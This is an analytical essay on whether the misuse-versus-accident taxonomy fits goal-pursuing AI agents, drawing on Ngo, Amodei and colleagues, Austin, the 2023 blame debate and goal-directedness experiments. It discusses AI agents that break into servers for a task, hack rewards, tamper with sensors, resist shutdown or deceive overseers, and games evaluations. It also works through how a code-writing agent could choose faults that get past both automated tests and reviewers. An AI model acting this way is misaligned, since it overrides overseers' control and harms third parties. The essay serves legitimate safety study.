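In his October 2024 talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo proposed, "in the spirit of a provocation", that people stop distinguishing misuse from misalignment. He said that AI systems were still tools that humans used, but that as they become agents, misusing one will mean telling it to do something autonomously. He argued that what follows will look much the same as when a misaligned system acts without being told, "except for the very first bit". For example, an engineer at a breached company may see identical entries in the server's log whether a thief sent the agent or the agent broke in on its own to get a file for an innocent task, and she will fix the same security hole in either case.

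Part of Ngo's argument is that the technical work overlaps. Besides the similarities in monitoring and in the search for hidden triggers, he pointed to steganography, in which AI systems pass concealed messages to one another. One system could give another an input that makes it do something bad. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its safety training, poses the same technical problem, though the sender is usually human. In the example of the woman's inbox, a filter that caught the stranger's email would also have caught it if another AI agent had written the planted line.

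Ngo also argued that the distinction is a poor guide for governance because the threats within each category differ so much. Terrorists and militaries could both misuse AI to build biological weapons, but the two cases could call for opposite policies. People usually discuss the risk that terrorists might build them with freely available AI models, which is a reason to restrict those models. Ngo thought the worst biological weapons probably come from militaries. A state that wants them will have capable AI whether or not anyone releases a model, and open models may help everyone else defend themselves. Threats from misaligned systems vary too. One on a lone server in the Bahamas is a very different threat from one that a major military has deployed throughout its forces.

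Ngo proposed replacing the distinction with the idea of a misaligned coalition, a group of humans and AI systems "attempting to grab power in illegitimate ways", such as a terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation. The humans or the AI systems might be in charge, or nobody might know which, and he thought that most technical and governance work could proceed without finding out. He preferred to sort coalitions by size. People who worry about small coalitions fear that AI will spread too widely, while those who worry about large ones fear that control of it will be too concentrated. He admitted that he had no clear classification beyond this.

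In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) had already described a case in which human and AI aims are hard to separate. Her character Bob considers buying an AI system to devise strategy for his business. It will make the business thrive, but he suspects that if everyone keeps buying such systems, the systems will control everything within a few hundred years. He buys it anyway. The systems' only goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name, and they eventually devote all the resources in the universe to that. Grace argues that this outcome required both a human misuser and a misaligned AI. It may also have been an accident by the system's makers or by the legislators who left the decision to people like Bob.

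Her example supports Ngo's doubts about the categories, but it does not fit his replacement well. Bob wants to improve his business rather than grab power, and he is more like the factory owner than a terrorist. A misaligned coalition would also not obviously include the agent that breaks into a server for one useful file, or the man who cheats pensioners. Ngo was discussing threats from artificial general intelligence (AGI), where illegitimate power may be the right thing to look for, but his concept is too narrow to replace misuse in general.

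### Why the source of the aim still matters

How much the "very first bit" matters depends on the remedy. Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into stages, which they call the Misuse Chain. Somebody acquires the necessary capabilities and carries out the misuse, the misuse causes harm by some route, and society then responds. Measures that interrupt the route to harm often work regardless of who or what began it. For example, an email filter can check for signs of fraud without identifying who wrote the message or whether AI wrote it. Other measures depend on there being a human culprit. A developer can check new customers against lists of known scammers and close the accounts of those who break its rules, and courts can punish people who have already done harm.

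When Anthropic discovered the GTG-1002 campaign, it banned the accounts involved. This was sensible because the malicious intent came from the customers using them. If Claude had attacked the thirty organisations to pursue an objective it had acquired in training, Anthropic would have had to restrict or retrain the model, because banning the accounts would have left every other customer using a model with the same objective.

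Shah and colleagues keep misuse and misalignment apart because of differences like these. Their plan for misuse concentrates on preventing malicious people from gaining access to dangerous capabilities, and they note that the threat of imprisonment already deters many people from causing severe harm. Their plan for misalignment starts with improving the feedback the system receives in training, so that it does not acquire bad objectives. The two plans share some measures, including monitoring and access control, which supports part of what Ngo said. Shah and colleagues also allow for mixtures, such as a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of the developer's computers. They would combine measures from both plans in such a case, which requires knowing that both a human and an AI are at fault.

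Another reason to keep the distinction is that reducing one risk may increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make this argument about AGI, by which they mean AI that surpasses humans in virtually all cognitive abilities. An aligned system pursues the goals of some group, which they call the alignment target. If the target is the staff of one company, the system gives no weight to anyone else's interests, and members of the staff could use it to dominate everyone else. A badly misaligned system would be of little use for establishing a dictatorship because it would not reliably follow the plan.

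This conflict does not follow from the concept of alignment alone. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, the target of alignment could include every being whose interests matter morally, leaving no one outside it to be harmed. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not so obedient that a tyrant could rely on it. They conclude that whether the tradeoff exists is an empirical question about the techniques developers use.

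Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of their answers, aiming to make the models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty also make a model more useful to a poisoner. Training for harmlessness is meant to prevent this, but users keep finding ways round it, and anyone who can modify the model can remove it with a small amount of further training. *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback*, which introduced a variant in which a language model supplies the ratings, acknowledges that the method makes it easier to train pernicious systems.

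The conflict is clearest with corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it. Researchers want this property because a corrigible system with the wrong goals would let its developers fix them. But anyone who gained control of such a system could give it whatever goals they chose. A system that refused to change its goals might resist a would-be dictator, but if its goals were wrong, it would also resist the people trying to fix them.

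Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative, and they examined only a few techniques. They also found measures that avoid the tradeoff. Making a system's behaviour more stable under unusual inputs could protect it against jailbreaks without making it easier to redirect. Slowing the competition between developers, requiring outside risk assessments and clarifying who is liable for harm could reduce both risks. If governments relied mainly on such measures, they would lose little by following Ngo's advice to ignore who is in charge.

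Ignoring the distinction between misuse and misalignment could mislead a developer. A training method that made an AI system obey its owners completely would remove the AI's own aims from a misaligned coalition of humans and AI, but it would also give the humans a more reliable weapon. Someone who asked only whether the coalition was dangerous might see little change, even though the risk from misalignment had fallen and the risk from misuse had risen. Noticing this requires asking whose aims the system serves, and that question makes sense only for a system that can pursue aims. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung state that their argument presupposes an AGI with goals, so their use of "misuse" cannot depend on thinking of AI as passive.

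## Accident and malfunction, and whose intention they refer to

Misuse requires somebody who wants the harm. People call a harm an accident when they have looked for such a person and found nobody. The word "accident" therefore gives some information about the humans involved but very little about the machine, which may have been broken, confused, or successfully doing something its makers never asked for.

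The 2016 work that brought the division between misuse and accident into AI policy gives examples of accidents that show how active some systems were expected to be.

### What counted as an accident in 2016

Amodei and colleagues worded their definition of accidents in more than one way. The shortest version describes them as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of AI systems. In a longer version, a human designer "had in mind" an objective or task, perhaps only informally, and the system designed for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". Both versions refer to the designer's intentions and neither depends on what the system is pursuing, so they apply equally to a robot that falls down the stairs and to one that deceives the caretaker.

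"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the process went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, or may know the right one but be unable to check it often enough. For example, an office cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but nobody wants it to ask about every item. Even with the right objective, the robot may act badly because it has learned too little, as when it tries a new way of mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.

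Reward hacking comes under the wrong objective. The designer gives the system a reward, a number that it learns to maximize, and the system finds an easy way to a high score that satisfies the letter of the objective but defeats its purpose. The robot in the third case above does this with its sheet. Amodei and colleagues suggest that it might also disable its own vision, or hide from people so that they cannot tell it about new kinds of mess. An objective of this sort leads to harmful results even if the system learns perfectly from unlimited data. They add that an agent may have to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way. So although better vision will lead a car to hit fewer pedestrians, better reasoning may help a robot find more ways to hack its reward.

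Karnofsky also classed a more alarming example as an accident. DeepMind had built a system that learned to play Atari games by maximising its score. A much more capable system, acting outside a game, could instead alter the sensor that reports its reward so that the sensor always showed the maximum, and then keep people from shutting it down or changing it back for as long as possible. Karnofsky called this a formally correct solution to the problem the designers had set, though probably not the one they wanted. He warned that people might struggle to tell bad behaviour from clever and desirable behaviour. His impression then was that a global catastrophe of this kind was not very likely, and he thought the idea made sense only for certain kinds of AI.

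Karnofsky's example counts against the claim that people designed the misuse versus accident division for passive artifacts. The system in it tampers with its sensor and evades the off switch. It has not broken down, nobody is using it to do these things, and Karnofsky knew it had a goal.

One could reply that he and Amodei and colleagues included active systems in the class but described them as if they were passive. On this view, a wrong objective function is a design error like a wrong measurement on a blueprint, and the designer corrects it in the same way. This reply has some merit, since sorting faults by stage does place them all in the designer's work. But the remedies in the same paper are hard to reconcile with it.

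Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room and a vase stands in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. One remedy is to subtract a penalty *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) for the difference between the room's present state, *s*ᵢ, and its initial state, *s*₀. Amodei and colleagues call this very naive, because the robot would then resist changes that anybody else made to the room. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, although "nothing" is hard to define when the robot is holding a heavy box. They also consider penalising influence itself, so that the robot does not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it has no plan to spill it. But the robot might then smash the vase at once to remove its option of smashing it later.

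These precautions are meant for a system that responds to each new rule by searching for the best result the rule allows, which a passive machine such as a lathe does not do. The remedy claim, that people attach remedies for passive things to the label "accident", is therefore false of the paper that gave AI researchers their standard definition of the term. It may still be true of people who adopted the word without reading the paper.

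### Unintended by whom

A harmful event can be defined as an accident relative to a party if that party helped to cause it but was not trying to bring it about, either as an end or as a means. The party may be the developer, the user or, if it has an objective in the sense explained earlier, the system.

The same event can then be an accident relative to one party and not to another. If a locksmith teaches a class and a pupil uses what she learned to burgle a house, nobody would call the burglary an accident. The locksmith did not want it to happen, but the pupil did. In ordinary speech, an event is an accident only if nobody whose intentions count was trying to bring it about. Whether the three cases below are accidents in this sense depends on whether the system is one of the parties that count.

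| Case | Developer | User | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car hits a pedestrian it took for background | Not sought | Not sought | Not sought |
| The robot covers the mess | Not sought | Not sought | Sought, as a means to reward |
| The agent breaks into a server for a useful file | Not sought | Not sought | Sought, as a means to its task |

The collision is an accident relative to all three parties, since a car that cared about arriving on time would find it just as unwelcome as the passenger would.

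Looking at the sheet doesn't show whether the robot meant to hide the mess. Suppose someone replaces the sheets with transparent ones. If the robot turns its camera to the wall instead, its goal was to see no mess, and the sheet was a means to that. If training only gave it a habit of throwing sheets over things, it will keep throwing the transparent ones even though they bring no reward, and the covering was an accident relative to the robot as well.

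The agent in the fourth case passes this test more clearly, because it encountered a locked server and found a way in. The break-in is still an accident under Amodei and colleagues' definition. The two-way division uses only the developer and user columns, where the break-in and the car crash look identical.

### Austin's donkeys

People often use "by accident" and "by mistake" interchangeably, but J. L. Austin argued in *A Plea for Excuses* that a story or two would convince anyone that they are completely different. In his stories, you and I each have a donkey, and the two graze in the same field. In the first, I decide to shoot mine, but the donkey I aim at and hit turns out to be yours. In the second, I aim at my own donkey, but the animals move as I fire and I hit yours. Austin leaves the reader to decide which phrase fits each story. Most readers say that I shot your donkey by mistake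 in the first, where I hit what I aimed at but had misidentified it, and by accident in the second, where I hit something else.

Hansen and Chemla (2015), in *Linguistic experiments and ordinary language philosophy*, tested Austin's claims with formal experiments. They found support for his distinction between "accident" and "mistake", but not for some of his others, such as the one between "intentionally" and "deliberately". Rudrum (2013), in *Shooting a Donkey*, is less sure that the distinction between accident and mistake holds, and examines it through an Ian McEwan novel in which a fatal accident leads to a mistake that shapes the plot.

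By Austin's standard, the self-driving car made a mistake, because it took a pedestrian for background. If it had recognised her but skidded into her on ice, the collision would have been an accident. The designer of the cleaning robot also made a mistake. He chose "no mess in view" as the goal, got exactly that, and then found it was not what he wanted.

If I send a farmhand to clear my gateway and he shoots your donkey, which is standing in it, I can hardly say that I shot it by accident or by mistake. I would have to say that the farmhand shot it, and you would want to know what I had told him to do and why he had a gun. I never wanted your donkey dead, but "accident" seems the wrong word because somebody took aim. The firm whose agent broke into the server is in much the same position, except that it cannot pass any of the blame to the agent, as I might to the farmhand.

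Austin also thought that different excuses refer to breakdowns at different stages of acting, which include taking in information, appreciating the situation, invoking principles, planning, and controlling the execution. The car failed to take in information, while a skid would be a failure of execution. The agent understood its situation, planned well and carried out its plan. If it failed at any stage, it was in invoking principles, because a decent employee would have considered that the server belonged to someone else. "Accident" in the technical sense covers a failure at any stage, but an engineer who pictures a skid or a blind spot will inspect the agent's perception and control and find nothing wrong with either.

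This gives some support to the misdescription claim, but ordinary usage can't settle the matter. Austin held that ordinary language embodies the experience of many generations and is the first word on a subject, but that people can improve on it and supersede it. Those generations had no experience with AI agents. Researchers may define "accident" by the designer's intention, but other people may take them to mean something else.

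### The argument over blame

That worry started the 2023 debate, although the debate was mostly about the developer. On 30 January of that year Krueger, who believes that most existential risk from AI is structural, complained in a post that the word "accident" excuses developers. John Wentworth replied that he associated the word with exactly what Krueger wanted to describe, a painfully obvious risk that nobody mitigated. His reason was that industrial accidents are usually like that.

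Rohin Shah said that "accident" invites blame when a company has deployed a product, as in his example of the Boeing crashes, but granted that in other cases it suggests nobody is at fault. He thought "structural" was more of an excuse, since it implies that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but still feared that talk of accidents would lead people to think developers only had to be more careful, when the incentives around them push towards less care.

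Steven Byrnes did not see why anyone would think an accident blameless. His example was a man who drives with his eyes closed for twenty seconds on a dare and accidentally goes through the front door of an IKEA. Olivier Coutu answered that people who work in road safety are giving up the noun "accident" because it suggests that no one is to blame. To him, it sounds like a child who carelessly breaks a vase and says "it was an accident" to escape blame. He had no objection to "an accidental collision", which only rules out a deliberate one. Another commenter noted that some car insurers write "collision" to describe the event without addressing fault. Byrnes conceded that an article Coutu had linked supported Coutu's view, but trusted his own experience of the word more.

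Byrnes thought the child was claiming to deserve much less blame than for breaking the vase on purpose, and perhaps none, depending on the circumstances. *A Plea for Excuses* has a similar remark, that few excuses "get us out of it completely". Calling something an accident seems to reduce blame by an amount that depends on what the speaker could have foreseen, so Krueger's complaint is strongest where developers could foresee a great deal.

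People also disagree about whether foreseen harm can be an accident. Krueger asked Rob Bensinger, whose version of the division depends on what developers intended, whether "intend" meant that they sought the outcome or only that they could predict it. Krueger himself replied to Byrnes that "a known side-effect is not an accident". Lawyers distinguish harm that someone aims at from harm that they know will follow, recklessly risk, or ought to have foreseen, but the division between misuse and accident has only two categories, and people draw the line between them in different places.

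Two fatal crashes show the difficulty. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) re-examines the scheme of Amodei and colleagues against real cases. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as she crossed outside a crosswalk. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck near Williston, Florida, because the system did not distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. Raji and Dobbe point out that both products were in effect undergoing public testing, so their makers expected failures. American investigators blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" after finding that its managers could review how the human operators behaved behind the wheel but rarely did. In the Tesla case, the investigators named over-reliance on the automation among the key causes.

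Both companies could say that they did not intend the deaths. They would find it harder to say that the failures were unexpected, as the longer definition of Amodei and colleagues requires, when the purpose of a test is to find failures. Raji and Dobbe conclude that a definition based on the designer's intentions assumes that the designer is benevolent and gives too little weight to everyone else the system affects. That is a serious objection to the accident category, but it has nothing to do with whether AI is passive, since neither collision served a goal the car was pursuing.

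Another commenter suggested replacing "accident" with "recklessness", but Bensinger opposed this. He argued that researchers who do not feel reckless would conclude that the term did not apply to them, and that the discussion would turn to developers' psychology instead of the properties of the AI. He thought the main fault of "accident" was that it sounds minor, like breaking a plate. But his own definition also depends on developers' psychology, specifically on what they intended. A term for the properties of the AI would have to mention its objectives.

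### What the word brings to mind

Byrnes had a practical reason for keeping the distinction. He found that newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone assume that somebody would use it to do so, even after he has told them repeatedly that he means an AI whose operators don't want that. He therefore uses the accident category to draw attention to AI systems that act against their operators' wishes.

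*Proposal*, the post in favour of the name "accident risk", has the same purpose. It appeared by the middle of May 2023 and contains two versions of an invented conversation. In the first, Alice keeps asking Bob whether he is worried about misuse, and his talk of machines that kill people in pursuit of a goal confuses her. In the improved version, Bob says "accident risk", and Alice thinks of a car crash or an industrial accident and asks whether he wants more laboratory testing. Bob has to explain that even testing would be risky, because the damage could spread far beyond the laboratory, and Alice moves on to biohazards. The post puts the chance that she will look into the subject at about 30%, up from 10%.

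Those figures are guesses about a fictional person, but the conversation illustrates the misdescription claim fairly well, even though its author wrote it to promote the word. Alice now knows that nobody wants the disaster, but she first pictures a passive machine, and the first remedy she proposes suits one. Bob has left the goal out of his explanation to make himself understood.

*Proposal* calls AI just a machine, but it acknowledges that people often model AI as having something like human motivation, and says that "from the point of view of the creators" the event is still an accident with heavy machinery. This uses "accident" in the relative sense and names the creators as the party who did not intend the event. One reader who liked the idea mentioned a different drawback. "Accident" suggests a departure from a safe normal course, but he thought bad outcomes were the normal course with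 AI and people would have to work hard to avoid them.

A short exchange under Krueger's post bears more directly on passivity. The commenter zeshen defended the distinction by comparing AI with guns. Better safety procedures would help prevent an actor from killing someone with a real gun he mistook for a prop, whereas preventing a school shooting calls for better laws and security. Krueger replied that AI is very unlike a gun, and zeshen agreed, especially about AI systems that pursue outcomes rather than behave like tools. The distinction is easy to explain with a gun because only the person holding it decides where it points.

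Human intentions may also be too vague to settle every case. Byrnes described a war in which each side tells its AI system to win and everyone dies in the crossfire, which he admitted was neither an accident nor misuse as he used the words. Krueger said it would be odd to claim the designers intended that outcome, and suggested that intentions are best thought of as incomplete specifications. On a smaller scale, the intentions of the firm that gave its agent an ordinary task were also incomplete. The firm wanted the task done but had no view about the other company's server, because no one had thought about it, and the agent supplied that part of the plan.

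### Accidents without reference to malice

Another engineering tradition starts from what people stand to lose. In the same debate, Erich Grunewald remarked that people in aviation call every crash an accident, even though everyone knows that planes sometimes crash and manufacturers take the risk very seriously. He recalled that the systems safety researcher Nancy Leveson defines an accident as roughly an unplanned and undesired loss. This definition does not specify whose plans count, and an AI agent may plan a break-in many steps ahead. But the methods that grew out of this tradition depend little on who planned the loss.

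*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies such methods to AI agents that write code inside the company that develops them. The analysis begins with losses, which are outcomes the company's stakeholders regard as unacceptable, such as the loss of proprietary information or of human control over the company's code. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if surrounding conditions are bad enough. One hazard in the analysis is that the safeguards do not match what the AI model can do.

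The "system" here includes the staff, the monitoring software and the company's rules as well as the model. A hazard can arise even though no part has failed. Suppose a reviewer checks code changes properly, but the agent produces them faster than any reviewer can read them. Both are doing what the company asked. Carlucci and colleagues contrast this approach with older methods such as fault trees, which trace a bad outcome to the failure of individual parts.

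An analyst could treat the break-in the same way. The loss is the other company's confidential file. The hazard is that an agent able to get past a lock had a connection to the outside world, and nobody would notice in time how the agent used it. The analyst can record all this and recommend closing the connection without deciding whether the agent intended anything. So she can call the break-in an accident, in this sense of the word, without assuming that the agent is passive.

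Defining accidents only by losses leaves out the AI system's aims, but it also leaves out the aims of anyone misusing the system. If a thief had sent the agent, the file would be just as lost and the connection just as dangerous, so this definition cannot separate accidents from misuse.

This approach still requires someone to decide whose losses count. Carlucci and colleagues take the developer's point of view and treat society as a higher-level stakeholder, whose losses may be different. The firm that ran the agent lost nothing in the break-in and may have gained a useful file. A safety analysis limited to that firm's interests could miss the event, at least until the firm faced legal action.

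### Loss of control as a malfunction

Bengio and colleagues use "malfunction" as a main category, rather than "accident" or a list of losses. A malfunction occurs when a system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways. Their chapter on malfunctions has two parts, one on reliability and one on loss of control. The term avoids the dispute over whether accidents are anyone's fault, though a company that reports a malfunction may hope that people will blame the machine.

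To say that something has malfunctioned, one needs to know its function. A kettle is for boiling water because people make and buy kettles for that purpose, so a kettle that stays cold has malfunctioned. Calling something a malfunction therefore still depends on what its designer intended. This causes no trouble with a kettle, since there is no other standard by which a cold kettle could be working well. But the cleaning robot that covers the mess has succeeded by the standard of its reward, even though it has malfunctioned by the standard of the people who wanted a clean office. Similarly, an AI system that deceives its overseers to keep running might be working very well.

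"Malfunction" is therefore an even less natural word for such cases than "accident", since a locksmith whose pupil became a burglar might at least call that an unfortunate accident. But this doesn't support the claim that the taxonomy has a gap. Bengio and colleagues discuss at length systems that undermine human oversight, so they do have a place for active systems, although its heading suggests a faulty device.

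The break-in is still hard to place. The report treats cyberattacks as a form of malicious use, along with scams, manipulation, and biological and chemical risks. Since no human wanted this break-in, it would presumably go under malfunctions. But it does not fit well with the reliability problems, because the agent may have done its task correctly. Nor is it loss of control as the report defines it, because the firm could still switch the agent off. A security officer who wanted to protect the server would learn more from the material on cyberattacks, although its place under malicious use implies a human attacker.

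## What it means for an artifact to be passive

Here, calling an artifact passive means only that the harm it does never brings it closer to an outcome it is pursuing. A kettle is passive because it gains nothing by staying cold. The division between misuse and accident fits AI systems as well as it fits kettles only if AI systems are passive too.

People who compare AI with ordinary tools often assume this much. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025), which came out of a November 2024 meeting of more than 45 AI experts and practitioners hosted by Mozilla and Columbia University, compares systems designed for harm to weapons, and general-purpose systems to a hammer, which can be "weaponized deliberately, or cause accidental harm through carelessness or other factors". The paper sorts risks by the intentions of a system's builder and users, and adds a category for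 systems that people deploy too early or misunderstand. The AI agent that breaks into another company's server for a useful file would come under unintentional harm, which covers any unwanted result from a system built without harmful intent. But the hammer comparison fits that agent poorly, because a hammer doesn't go after things it needs for a task.

### Active, erratic and complicated things

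A passive artifact can do a lot on its own. A chemical plant heats, pumps and mixes all night with hardly anyone present, and it can explode with nobody near the controls, but the explosion does not advance any goal of the plant's. The Morris worm was even more active, but overloading computers until they stopped working only hindered its spread.

A passive artifact can also be unpredictable. Nobody can say where a roulette ball will land, but the ball has no objective. Having an objective makes a system's results easier to predict but its individual actions harder. A beginner who plays a strong chess program can be sure of losing, but she can't say what its next move will be, and if she blocks one line of attack she should expect another.

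Complexity doesn't determine whether an artifact is passive either. A nuclear power station has far more parts than a car's navigation program, but only the program has an objective in the sense used here. It chooses routes to shorten the journey, and when a road closes it picks another. If it sends thousands of cars down a quiet street to save each driver a minute, the same rerouting that shortens the journeys causes the traffic that residents complain about. This doesn't make the program dangerous, because it can only choose among the roads on its map, and the council can solve the problem by closing the street. A system can therefore fail to be passive without being clever, malicious or hard to control.

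The same navigation device is passive with respect to other harms. If it overheats and burns the driver's hand, for example, the burn does nothing to shorten the journey. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether an artifact is passive with respect to a particular harm than whether it is passive altogether.

### A causal test for objectives

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, if those actions had different effects. This test is useful because almost anything can look purposeful after the fact. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. If the pipe had been wider, the rock would have been no bigger. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably charge something else if it learned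 that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

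0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it heads left, the chance is 0.3. Now suppose the experimenter makes the ice so treacherous that the mouse goes the wrong way three times in four. The two chances swap, and the mouse does best by setting off away from the cheese. A mouse that learns about the ice and changes direction is after the cheese, whereas a clockwork mouse that always runs right is not.

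The same method can separate ends from means. If the experimenter hands out cheese wherever the mouse stands, the mouse will stop adjusting to the ice, because its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. Similarly, an investigator could ask whether the agent would still have tried to break into the server if the file had been useless for the task and the agent had known it. If not, the break-in was a means to finishing the task.

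A hammer fails the causal test at once. Put an egg where the nail was and it comes down just as hard.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat by itself is not an agent, even though it turns on the heating when the room is cold. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler on the same switch, the thermostat would keep turning it on in a cold room, and the room would get colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent.

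A trading program may or may not be passive. One that sells whenever a share drops by 5% will keep selling even if its own sales are driving the price down, and may help to cause a crash that ruins its owner. A different program might estimate how each of its orders moves the price and adjust the next order to make more money. If placing large orders and then cancelling them moved prices in its favour, this second program could learn to deceive other traders that way because it would serve its objective, while the program with the fixed rule would never learn to do so.

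A language-model agent is harder to classify. Its developer normally fixes the numbers that determine the model's responses before release, and Kenton and colleagues hold that a policy frozen after training is in general not an agent, although the training process is. On a strict reading, the agent that broke into the server would be as passive as the thermostat, and only its developer's training process would have an objective. But their reason is that a frozen policy won't adapt when its actions start to have different effects, and a language-model agent often can, by reading about the change or discovering it through trying something. They remark that a human can easily be told about such a change in ordinary language, and so can a language model. An agent that finds a folder locked and looks for another copy has adapted without anyone retraining it.

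The test can also give an unwelcome result for a system that its designers consider safe. Critics worry that recommendation systems nudge users towards extreme views, because people with such views click more predictably. One proposed remedy was to reward the system for the clicks a model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. "Discovering Agents", which Tom Everitt co-wrote after helping to propose this remedy, identifies a flaw in it. If engineers build the model from records of past users, how people react to extreme content affects the predictions, and therefore what the system learns to recommend. The system may still be influencing opinions in pursuit of its objective, though the usual diagram of the design doesn't show this.

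The verdict depends on what the investigator includes in her model. If she models the break-in with the file but without the agent's task, the method will label the file as something the agent sought for its own sake. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, add that in an example like the mouse's, the method finds an agent if the investigator includes certain extra variables and none if she omits them, although the two models are essentially the same. They replace the yes-or-no verdict with a measure on which a system is more goal-directed if one can better predict its behaviour by supposing that it pursues some goal.

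### Two checks and something that searches

An objective matters for safety partly because it can invalidate a common way of calculating risk. Suppose a software company checks every code change with an automated test and a human reviewer, each of which misses 1% of faults. If the misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given fault is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

The chance that both miss a fault is the chance that the test misses it, multiplied by the chance that the reviewer misses it *given that the test did*. If the two checks are independent, the second chance is 1%. But suppose an AI agent writes the code with the objective of getting changes accepted. The agent then has a reason to favour faults that neither the test nor the reviewer will notice. If every fault that gets past the test also gets past the reviewer, the second chance is 100%, the chance that both miss a fault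 rises to 1 in 100, and the reviewer adds no protection.

The joint figure can't exceed 1 in 100 as long as each check actually misses only 1% of mistakes. But the company measured those rates on mistakes that nobody had selected to get through. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the possible faulty versions of a change would pass both checks, and the agent can try versions privately, perhaps because it can read the test's code and has seen the reviewer's past comments. Its chance of finding a version that passes is about 1% if it tries 100 at random, and about 63% if it tries 10,000.

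These last figures apply when failed attempts have no consequences for the agent. If the agent had to submit every version, the company would almost certainly catch the first one and investigate. Hiding the details of a check or limiting the number of attempts can therefore restore some of the protection.

Passive things can also fail together. A power cut can silence two alarms, and even in systems without AI, engineers have made bad mistakes by assuming independence without checking. But once they give each alarm its own supply, the power cut doesn't adapt to get around that fix.

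### Experiments on goal-directedness

Some recent experiments come close to the causal test. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, find its way through mazes drawn in text. The model could see the whole maze and chose one step at a time. In some mazes a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the model had to fetch a key first, and it did so in 100% of runs. In others the key was still there but the door was gone, and the model picked up the key in 17% of runs. Changing what the key would achieve therefore changed how often the model picked it up.

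The 17% is also informative, because a system pursuing only the goal would have had no reason to go out of its way for a useless key. In the maze without a door, 75% of the model's wasteful moves took it towards the key. In a third kind of maze, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67% of runs. It seems to have been partly following a habit, perhaps because keys in stories and games usually open something.

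Other results suggest that the model was not just defaulting to one direction. It did about equally well when Arghal and colleagues reflected or rotated a maze, or swapped the start with the goal. They also trained small programs to decode the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map, with approximate positions for the model and the goal. The model's moves broadly agreed with this map. Arghal and colleagues think such internal evidence is necessary because a system with misaligned goals could behave well whenever that was useful to it.

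A model may have an objective and still not pursue it very hard. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) measured how fully models use their abilities for a given goal. It tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on block-building tasks, running each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. In the simplest task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks of unknown height. It could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of about 10%.

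Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately each model measured blocks when that was its whole job. From this they calculated how tall its towers should be if it took the same care in the larger task. Its score was

goal-directedness = (actual height − random height) / (height at full ability − random height).

For example, if random pairs of blocks averaged 15 cm, a model could average 18 cm by fully using its ability, and its actual towers averaged 17.4 cm, it would score 2.4/3, or 0.8. A model that measures poorly could still score 1 by fully using the ability it has.

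No model appeared fully goal-directed on this task, although the shortfalls of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were small enough that they might have been due to chance. All the models took fewer measurements when measuring was only a step in building a tower. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once, despite writing that it should probably take several measurements. Models did slightly better when urged to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter.

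An agent that makes little effort is still an agent, so this does not show that the models were passive. In another task, the models had to plan and build two towers of similar height while the environment replaced 20% of their actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted them with passages from Wikipedia. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high, which suggests that they corrected for the disruptions, as a passive tool such as a hammer cannot.

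Both experiments used toy settings, and Everitt and colleagues tested models in early 2025 that are old by now. The researchers left out "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, because these kept inventing the environment's replies. Both experiments also tested objectives that the experimenters had supplied, so they don't show whether training gives models other objectives. That limitation matters less for passivity than it may seem, because a system can find its own way to pursue an objective it was given. Outside such experiments, OpenAI agents with effectively impossible test tasks looked for other ways to satisfy the evaluation, according to The Indian Express in *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* (2026).

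So at least some language-model agents have objectives in the modest sense the causal test requires, though they pursue them unevenly and act partly out of habit. It is harder to say how worrying this is.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are prominent defenders of treating AI as a tool. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society over decades, and they argue that people "can and should remain in control of" it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They think viewing AI as a humanlike intelligence is inaccurate and doesn't help to explain its effects on society. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control even when AI is far more advanced, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling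 AI.

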